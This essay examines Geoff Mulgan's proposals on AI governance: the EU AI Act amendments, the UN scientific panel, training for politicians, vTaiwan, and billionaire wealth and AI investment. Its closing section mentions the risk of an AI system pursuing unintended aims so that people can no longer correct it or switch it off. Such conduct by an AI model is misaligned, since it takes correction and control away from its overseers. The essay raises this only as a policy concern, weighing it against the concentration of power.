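Mulgan was right that the Act would run into trouble. The EU's first amendments to it took effect on 27 July 2026, according to Lewis Silkin's *The Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force today* (2026). They delay the rules for stand-alone high-risk systems until December 2027, and for high-risk systems inside other products until August 2028. The part of the Act closest to his idea is the regulatory sandbox, which The Brussels Times' *EU pushes back start date for high-risk AI rules in surprise deal* defines as a controlled environment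 for testing AI under a regulator's oversight. Member states now have until August 2027 to set up sandboxes, according to SCL's *Council of the EU approves AI Omnibus reforms*. The amendments also add bans, including one on AI systems that undress people in images. Amending the law in this way is slower than using the standing discretion Mulgan wanted regulators to have.

### A body for the whole world

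In the Carnegie interview, Mulgan said that in 2024 the world should at least create an AI equivalent of the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, whose scientists assess what is known about the climate for governments. The new body would document the main developments in AI and keep a register of the algorithms with the biggest impact. It would also log dangerous incidents and near misses, as airlines do, and write scenarios for two, four and six years ahead. He also wanted somebody to supply draft laws for governments to adapt, because he thought only a handful of the world's 200 or so governments had any deep capacity in AI. Powers to regulate and punish globally might come later. He said the body would not need much money.

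The shared assessment now exists. According to the United Nations, the General Assembly established the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI on 26 August 2025 and appointed its 40 members in February 2026. Euronews' *UN creates first global AI safety panel as tech insiders sound alarm* (2026) gives the vote as 117 to 2, with the United States and Paraguay opposed. The panel published its preliminary report on 1 July and will report again before a meeting of governments in New York in May 2027. Its findings confirmed Mulgan's diagnosis that most countries, including many advanced economies, lack the expertise to assess the most capable models.

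The panel's remit is narrower than the one Mulgan proposed. The General Assembly excluded military uses, and the panel must be "policy-relevant but not policy-prescriptive", so it will not draft laws. Its next steps are briefs on particular subjects, such as child safety, with no mention of a regular set of scenarios. Its independence is also in question. Ahmed (2026) reported in *UN Acknowledges 'Conflicts' of Interest After Byline Times Exposes AI Panel’s Ties* that the panel has close ties to donors who had financed the AI companies it assesses.

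For incidents, several partial substitutes exist. The OECD has a common reporting framework with 29 criteria, seven of them mandatory, but its own monitor draws on the press (OECD, *Trends in AI incidents and hazards reported by the media*, 2026). Airlines, by contrast, also learn from near misses that journalists never hear about. The AI Incident Database is a separate public catalogue, and its advice to governments is still about how to begin. McGregor (2026), in *Notes for the Growing AI Safety Ecosystem*, suggests that they start with security incidents. Costa Rica asked for incident reports that different countries' systems could exchange at the UN's first Global Dialogue on AI Governance in July 2026, according to the United Nations transcript.

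There is also no world register of important algorithms. The EU has a database for high-risk systems, but it covers one market, and governments are not close to agreeing on a global register. CADE's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Co-Chairs’ Summary finally published* reports that the Dialogue drew delegations from 163 countries. The co-chairs saw agreement on four broad points: AI's promise, the divides between countries, human rights and the need for cooperation. UN Innovation Network's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance* does not include registers or model laws among those points, and the meeting had no power to bind anyone. The part of Mulgan's list that has been achieved is therefore the part that requires least of governments and companies.

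### The intelligence of government

A government still needs people who can use such advice. Mulgan told Carnegie that politics is "about the only serious profession which is treated as completely amateur", since a person can become prime minister without an hour of training. He wanted every country to have an academy for politicians. China requires regular training for its ministers and governors, Bloomberg runs a programme for American mayors, and Australia has the McKinnon Institute. He said his own Oxford degree in philosophy, politics and economics had been progressive a century ago but was no preparation for ambiguous scientific evidence.

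His own examples make training look less decisive than he suggested. When asked in the Jericho interview how Gordon Brown had handled the financial crisis so well, he said Brown had learnt on the job during ten years as chancellor. He praised China's training but also said that autocracies often suppress uncomfortable information, a problem that training does not solve.

The Horizon scandal is an even harder case for Mulgan, because by his account ministers were warned and had reasons to ignore the warning. Horizon was the Post Office accounting system whose faults led to the wrongful prosecution of hundreds of postmasters. Mulgan had looked into the project for the prime minister's office, and said he had warned bluntly that the technology looked flawed. He blamed the lack of technical expertise at the top, but also expedience and a wish not to alienate Japanese investors.

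He was more persuasive about machinery, where he identified something a government could build. After interviewing officials in several countries about the pandemic in 2022, he concluded that governments did significantly better when a central team could combine data, models and reports from the front line. Britain had "a perfectly smart chief scientist but no machinery of synthesis", and people in social care had no channel to decision-makers. This comparison is his own judgement, and countries also differed in geography, wealth and luck.

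In *Design, Policy and Government*, his slides for a December 2025 talk, Mulgan turned this into a general design. He put shared intelligence at the heart of every department and said most of government should run as a "mesh". In a mesh, ministries still pass orders down and reports up, but they also have joint budgets, targets and appointments, share data, and connect to local government, business and charities. He wanted clashes between departments to surface early so that politicians could settle them. On AI, he asked for fast experiments, new ways of buying it, shared evidence, and new combinations of AI and collective intelligence.

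The slides also sketch new kinds of institution. A protocol-based one would, like the internet, set the rules by which independent organisations connect and share data. Mulgan thought this highly suitable for energy. For social care, he preferred a loose network of small bodies that support one another, which he compared to a fungus.

A mesh makes it harder to tell who is responsible, and the HFEA's strength was that this was clear. When five departments share a target and miss it, the public does not know whom to blame. What happened to the old data ethics centre is a warning. It was dispersed, and the official reason was to put specialists "close to work" on adoption, which sounds quite like a mesh. That left Britain without a single body responsible for the ethics of data and AI.

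Mulgan kept to these themes in 2026, although the records are thin. The notes for Per Capita's *Plumbing with Sir Geoff Mulgan* (2026), an Australian podcast, present him as wanting government to get "the boring bits right". In *Institutions, innovations and ideas*, Flew introduces an episode about why large institutions so often resist innovation. According to ANZSOG's *What next for Public Innovation*, the organisers' summary of a lecture in Australia, Mulgan argued that governments need real capability at the centre to govern their use of AI, instead of relying on vendors' claims or isolated pilots.

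At Carnegie, Kaspersen asked him whether people use the word "ethics" cynically, and he agreed that it "risks being a spray-on aerosol". He was finishing a review of how governments train officials and politicians, and had found that governments rank ethical reasoning high among the skills they want but largely fail to teach it. He would have liked bodies with "ethics" in their titles to add "politics". Britain's body instead replaced "ethics" with "responsible", a word Kaspersen complained about in the same conversation.

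She also asked whether good leadership is a matter of character or of institutions. Mulgan said that people have to trust leaders to behave well under pressure, but that leaders have many incentives to fake it. He then turned to public accountability and the HFEA, so in practice he answered "institutions". That answer is more useful because a country can change its rules more easily than its candidates' character.

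### Asking the public

His example from democracy was vTaiwan, which consults Taiwan's public online about new laws. Bonime quotes him as saying at FutureFest that ministers first discuss the issues, the public then gives its views through a website, everyone discusses the proposals, and "finally a vote is called".

This account is broadly right but gets several facts wrong. Volunteers from a civic technology group called g0v built vTaiwan after a minister asked for help, and ran much of it. Participants marked short statements with "agree", "disagree" or "pass" in a program called Polis. The program groups people who answer alike and picks out statements that win support across the groups. Officials, companies and campaigners then discussed the results in public meetings. The process aimed for rough consensus, so it did not end in a vote, and ministers could adopt the result, change it or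 ignore it. In the best-known case, on Uber in 2015, the government wrote rules that followed much of what participants had agreed.

vTaiwan gave ministers better information and made it somewhat awkward to ignore, but it didn't transfer power as a binding vote would, which limits what the example can prove. This fits Mulgan's later description of such tools, in the Jericho interview, as a way to help people who dislike a decision accept it as fair. The GovLab's *Combining Human and Machine Intelligence for Enhanced Democracy with Sir Geoff Mulgan* (2023) reports that he cited Taiwan again in a November 2023 lecture and proposed AI assistants that would analyse candidates' policies and records for voters.

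In his slides, Mulgan supports the case for consultation with a survey finding that 69 per cent of people who feel they have a say in government trust it, compared with 22 per cent of those who feel they have no say. This does not show that consulting people creates trust, because supporters of the party in power may well both feel heard and trust the government.

### Can unfit politics repair itself?

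Mulgan told the Jericho interviewer that science would not make politics redundant, because it can establish the facts but "can't tell you what matters". During the pandemic, scientists could predict infections, but science couldn't settle how to weigh the young against the old. He wanted governments to use more data and experiments, and scientists to accept more public accountability for what they study.

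This leads to what he calls the science-politics paradox. He told Carnegie that only politics can guide science, but that politics in its current form is "woefully ill-suited" to the task. Helen Pearson, who also teaches at University College London, explains the paradox in much the same way in "The Science-Politics Power Struggle," her review of his book in *Issues in Science and Technology*.

The word "only" is too strong, partly on his own evidence. He called technical standards an extraordinary success of the past 50 years, and engineers and companies wrote many of them with little help from politicians. The UN panel notes that leading AI developers have also begun to restrict models that exceed the developers' own risk thresholds. But a company can rewrite its own threshold, and a standard for connecting devices does not settle who should bear a risk. Mulgan is right that somebody with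 public authority has to make choices of that kind.

The second half raises a practical problem, because politicians who are unfit to govern science would also have to vote for the academies, regulators and global bodies that he prescribes. The HFEA shows that they sometimes manage it. The Parliament that created the HFEA had no more training than today's, but it had a narrower subject and years to argue about it. Mulgan suspected that the HFEA came at the end of an era of confidence in public institutions.

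Mulgan's answer was to keep designing new institutions. He said the United Nations was a utopian fantasy ten years before its creation and common sense soon after. He also advised building new institutions between existing ones, as standards bodies do, so that they need not challenge established power. The UN panel fits this advice, which probably helped it win 117 votes. But guiding AI would at some point mean telling a company or a country to stop, and an institution that avoids challenging power can't do that. The United States, where most of the computing power is, voted against the panel even though it only writes reports.

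## Who did he say would control AI and gain from it?

Mulgan thought governments struggled to stand up to technology companies partly because politicians depend on rich people's money. He argued this in the January 2024 Carnegie Council interview, drawing on *The billionaire problem* (2023), an article he had written for Prospect two months earlier.

Mulgan argued that wealth is collecting in the hands of a few people, mainly men. Some of them also own the main channels of public communication, and he named Twitter (now X) and Mark Zuckerberg. Billionaires fund political parties, increasingly on the centre left as well as the right, so politicians often don't dare to propose serious taxes on them. Governments are also short of money after the financial crisis and the pandemic. That leaves companies to decide what AI is for, he said, and they build it for advertising and for customers with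 money rather than for care, education and democracy.

Mulgan didn't present the argument in that order. He complained about AI investment and about billionaires in separate parts of the conversation, and the link between the two is the weakest step in the argument. A company sells AI assistants to executives because executives can pay, and it would do the same if a million pensioners owned it in equal shares. Breaking up fortunes would change what AI companies build only if somebody with other priorities then spent the money, which in practice means a government buying technology for care homes.

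He also described billionaires as "hoarding" money. Two of them, each worth tens of billions, had agreed with him that they could probably give away 99 per cent without affecting their standard of living. That is surely true, but most large fortunes consist of shares, and a founder who gives away 99 per cent of his shares usually gives up control of his company. The shares he doesn't need to live on give him the power Mulgan worries about, which is a better reason for him to keep them than the addiction to money that Mulgan diagnoses in the article.

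### Assistants for executives

Mulgan's main example was the personal assistant, an AI system that learns someone's preferences and habits and then advises them. He expected much of the biggest AI investment of 2024 to go into them. He thought they had the most potential in care and welfare, for old people with several illnesses and complicated lives, but said companies were designing them mainly for "wealthy executives in the Global North" or for decisions about what to buy.

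Suppose an assistant reminds a woman of 85 which of her medicines clash, books her transport to hospital and tells her daughter when she stops eating. Much the same technology can arrange an executive's flights, and the executive's employer pays for that because it gets the benefit. The woman's assistant would save money for a hospital and a local council and time for her daughter, but none of the three has a reason to pay the whole cost. This is an ordinary case for public funding, and it would hold even if there were no billionaires.

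Mulgan made a similar complaint about democracy in his lecture of 16 November 2023. According to The GovLab's summary, he called for research on adapting personal assistants to democratic uses and noted that few people were working on this, despite all the investment in AI. He told Carnegie that a project he had worked on with the United Nations found "an enormous mismatch" between the world's spending on science and technology and the Sustainable Development Goals, the UN's list of global priorities. He gave no figures for AI, either then or in 2018, when he said that the money went mostly to analysis and prediction.

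A billion or more people now use conversational AI, so assistants did not remain a luxury for executives. But Mulgan's complaint still holds for assistants that can read an old woman's medical records, not just chat with her about her medication, and that have somebody responsible for their mistakes.

### Checking the numbers

Mulgan told Carnegie that "a little grounding in mathematics" helps with this subject. Several of the numbers in the conversation need it.

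He writes in his article that the richest 1 per cent took about half of all new wealth over a decade and two thirds in the two years to December 2021. These figures are fair roundings of the 54 and 63 per cent in a report by the charity Oxfam, but he moves from the 1 per cent to billionaires within a sentence. Anyone with more than $1 million is in Oxfam's top 1 per cent, including many people who merely own a house in London. The 1 per cent gained $26 trillion in those two years. When Oxfam published, billionaires were $2.6 trillion richer than before the pandemic, after a slight fall in 2022, so roughly nine tenths of the gain went to people below them. His figure for billionaires, $13 trillion, matches the one in Cyprus Mail's *Global billionaire tax could yield 250 billion annually* (2023).

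As an example of absurdity, Mulgan cited the fund for countries damaged by climate change, which governments launched at the COP28 summit in Dubai. He put it at $550 million, "if I remember right", and compared that to the price of one footballer. Initial pledges at the summit were about $661 million, according to Climate Funds Update (2026), but the difference doesn't affect his point. Loss and Damage Collaboration's *From plans to action* (2026) reports that pledges had reached $822 million by May 2026, of which contributors had paid in only $456 million. Billionaires' combined wealth grew by $2.5 trillion in 2025, according to Oxfam figures quoted by Private Banker International. At that rate, it grows by the fund's total pledges in about three hours.

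The fund is a weaker example of governments lacking money, because the United States could have afforded to pledge more. It pledged $17.5 million, about a sixth of Germany's $100 million, according to a table that NRDC (2023), an American environmental group, compiled at the summit.

Mulgan was wrong to tell Carnegie that there was "literally no data at all" on whether any signatories had kept the Giving Pledge, a promise by some 250 billionaires and their families to give away at least half their wealth in their lifetimes or their wills. His article had said only that hard data were very difficult to find. The Institute for Policy Studies, a left-leaning American think tank, had published *The True Cost of Billionaire Philanthropy* the day before the article appeared. The report found that the combined wealth of the 73 living American signatories who were billionaires in 2010 had risen from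 $348 billion to $828 billion by 2022.

A later report, the Institute for Policy Studies' *The Giving Pledge at 15*, calculated what each signatory had given as a share of their gifts plus their remaining wealth. Among the living Americans who signed in 2010, only Laura and John Arnold had given more than half. Of 22 signatories who had died, eight had done so. The living signatories haven't broken their word, since they can still give in their wills, but the data give his suspicion some support.

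The interviewer, Anja Kaspersen, said that professional services companies had valued the AI economy at about $150 trillion by 2025. Mulgan didn't question the figure, but his answer didn't rely on it. One such company, PwC, estimated in 2017 that AI would add $15.7 trillion, or 14 per cent, to the world economy in 2030, according to *The global economy will be $16 trillion bigger by 2030* (Chainey, 2017). That implies a world economy of about $112 trillion without AI, which is less than Kaspersen's figure for AI alone, perhaps because of a misplaced decimal point. The forecasting company IDC put AI's effect at just under $1.2 trillion for 2024, according to *AI will add $19.9 trillion to global economy by 2030, IDC predicts* (Axios, 2024). Kaspersen also compared the $150 trillion with the billionaires' $13 trillion, although the first is annual output and the second is accumulated wealth.

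### A deal like the last one

Mulgan's remedy was to repeat the American response to the fortunes of John D. Rockefeller and J. P. Morgan. Americans came to see such concentrated power as harmful, their government broke up companies, and by the 1950s the top rate of income tax was about 90 per cent. He described the bargain as letting technology raise productivity while making sure that "the losers get compensation and the winners don't get ridiculous gains". He wanted the same bargain as AI changes the labour market.

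Mulgan was right about the tax rate, but the change was slower and rougher than he made it sound. Congress passed its first antitrust law in 1890, and the top rate first went above 90 per cent 54 years later, in 1944, to pay for the Second World War. Mulgan hoped for a similar shift in ten or twenty years. An income tax would also miss much of today's wealth, because shares can rise for decades without producing taxable income. The EU Tax Observatory's *Global Tax Evasion Report 2024* found that billionaires' effective tax rates were 0 to 0.5 per cent of their wealth, and proposed a minimum of 2 per cent a year, which would raise close to $250 billion from fewer than 3,000 people.

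Mulgan wanted the G20, the group of large economies, to take this up. Its leaders promised in 2024 to cooperate on taxing the very rich, but they did not agree on a common tax. Two per cent of what billionaires now own is about $370 billion, roughly a seventh of what they gained in 2025. A tax of that size could pay for a great deal of care, but it would not stop wealth from concentrating. People who mainly fear billionaires' power would need a much higher rate or have to rely on antitrust.

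About a decade before the article, Mulgan had suggested a very high tax on wealth above a level such as £10 million, unless the owner put the money into philanthropy. He couldn't interest any economists in debating it. Under this plan, a billionaire could avoid the tax and still keep most of the influence that the money brings. For example, 80 per cent of what the Giving Pledge's 2010 signatories gave went to private foundations, which can hold money for years and which donors often control.

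Mulgan had a project under way to help compensate workers. About ten governments, coordinated mainly by Bangladesh, were using data to work out how jobs might change in textiles, furniture and leather, and to guide workers towards skills that employers will want in ten years. He had described the principle to Future of Good years earlier, saying that anyone making a decision about work should be able to see current data on skills, pay and even happiness in different jobs, along with the best analysis of future trends. He said this knowledge should be "a commons", meaning that everybody can use it.

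A machinist in Dhaka might learn that factories are automating her kind of stitching, that repair technicians earn more, and which course leads from one job to the other. Sharing this information makes sense because showing it to one more person costs almost nothing. But if 50,000 machinists see the same advice and take the same course, repair technicians' pay will fall. The machinist also needs an income while she retrains, which a forecast doesn't provide. The project therefore covers the cheap part of the twentieth-century deal but not the expensive part, which was financial compensation. Mulgan said "not a single billionaire" had offered even a tiny amount for the cheap part.

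### 2030 and the history of violence

Without such a deal, Mulgan said, the "dystopian prospect for 2030" was even more wealth in billionaires' hands, and misery for tens or even hundreds of millions of people as they lost their jobs. He meant this as a warning and did not put a probability on it. Billionaires' wealth has so far grown as he warned, reaching $18.3 trillion in 2025, 81 per cent more than in 2020, according to Oxfam America's *Billionaires 4,000 times more likely to hold political office than ordinary people*. The evidence on jobs is less clear. IDC's *The $22.5 Trillion AI Opportunity* found little evidence in June 2026 that AI was replacing workers on a large scale, though it expected major changes within five years. Employers can also cut jobs by not hiring, which is harder to see because nobody is dismissed.

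He also warned "hubristic AI billionaires" that regimes convinced of their right to be rich have ended up dead. He cited the French and Russian revolutions, and the German rising of the 1520s, in which he said the poor "slaughtered them in large numbers". The German example works against him, because although the peasants did kill some nobles, the princes' armies then killed tens of thousands of peasants and the old order survived. He mentions in his article that mercenaries mowed the rebels down, but not in the interview. Extreme inequality does not necessarily correct itself, even violently, and a government with better surveillance and weapons than the princes had might more easily prevent a correction.

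Mulgan nevertheless called himself pessimistic in the short run and optimistic in the longer run. In RNZ's *Rolling out big ideas* (2024), a New Zealand radio feature, he said the world would find a way through inequality within 10 or 20 years. The reason he gave at Carnegie reflected his temperament more than an argument, as he had faith that the world eventually deals with its "cosmic imbalances".

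### Who is paying for AI in 2026

Fitzgerald (2026), in *Follow the CAPEX*, put the total capital spending that Amazon, Google, Meta and Microsoft planned for 2026 at $720–740 billion. Much of it goes on data centres and the chips inside them. In the third quarter they spent over $210 billion, 84 per cent more than a year earlier. Stanciuc (2026), in *Big Tech has now committed more than $3 trillion*, reported that these four and Oracle had made longer-term commitments of more than $3 trillion for data centres, leases and energy, including over $1 trillion by Alphabet, Google's parent company.

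Very few organisations can spend on this scale, and even fewer people direct them. Zuckerberg controls most of the votes at Meta through special shares, though he owns a small part of the company. This fits Mulgan's worry about control rather well. Who gains is less clear, because shareholders will have subsidised everybody else's AI if the data centres never pay for themselves. *Wall Street wipes $1 trillion from the stock market* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) reports that the spending has reduced the companies' cash flow, and that fears about it helped to wipe $1 trillion off American technology shares in October.

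The best reply to Mulgan is that the benefits of AI spread even when ownership stays concentrated. Some developers publish their models' weights, the numbers that training produces, so anyone with suitable computers can run and adapt the models. Rival companies can then offer the same model, and competition pushes its price towards the cost of running it. A care charity in Dhaka could adapt a free model to Bengali-speaking patients without asking a billionaire for support. The neglected uses that Mulgan listed might therefore need far less investment than he assumed.

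Mulgan did not discuss free models in the Carnegie interview, but the reply has weaknesses. A free model still needs computers, which the charity would probably rent from one of the companies above. Developers can also stop publishing their newest models at any time. The main weakness is that cheap AI helps people as users but does little for them as workers. The machinist in Dhaka may get an excellent free assistant in the same year that she loses her wages. So the reply answers the complaint about assistants for executives well, but the case for compensation poorly. The notes to Flew's 2026 podcast with Mulgan include the question of why so few people seem to gain anything from more powerful technology, but not his answer.

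### Control by a few people, or by nobody

This argument assumes that AI does what its owners want. Loss of control is a different danger, in which an AI system pursues aims nobody intended and people can no longer correct it or switch it off. The blog post *The Oligarch Control Problem* (dw2, 2025) distinguishes the two dangers and argues that the danger from the few people who control the most advanced systems deserves as much attention as that from the systems themselves.

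Reducing the risk of losing control of AI can concentrate power, and spreading power can make AI harder to control. A perfectly obedient AI would end the fear of losing control but make its owner more powerful than ever. Breaking up the largest developers would spread power, but it would also give regulators more laboratories to watch and might make each one rush. Taxing billionaires would not directly affect whether AI obeys.

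Mulgan spoke most clearly about safety as a priority when he praised President Biden's executive order on AI for covering many fronts. He said it avoided "the trap" of Sunak's concern with safety alone. That was unfair to Sunak, who also promoted AI in medicine and business. Mulgan objected to putting safety above everything else, but he did not say that the risks were imaginary. In the Prospect article he also called Sunak's interview with Elon Musk "fawning". That interview closed the week of Sunak's AI safety summit, so Mulgan could see a prime minister worrying about dangerous AI while deferring to one of the richest men building it.

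Mulgan gave no view on losing control of AI in the available record of his talks. Kaspersen did not ask him about it. Mulgan thought the world might one day need to penalise companies or countries that "do something crazy", which would also be useful against runaway systems, but he was describing reckless people. On New Zealand radio he mentioned AI and drones "running the world" as a future that people picture easily, and complained that they cannot picture better welfare or democracy. According to the notes for his February 2026 appearance with Per Capita, the regular panellists discussed an essay on AI's dangers by Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, but the notes include no view of Mulgan's. He came closest to addressing the question in his article on AGI, where he wrote that machines can be aligned but did not explain how.
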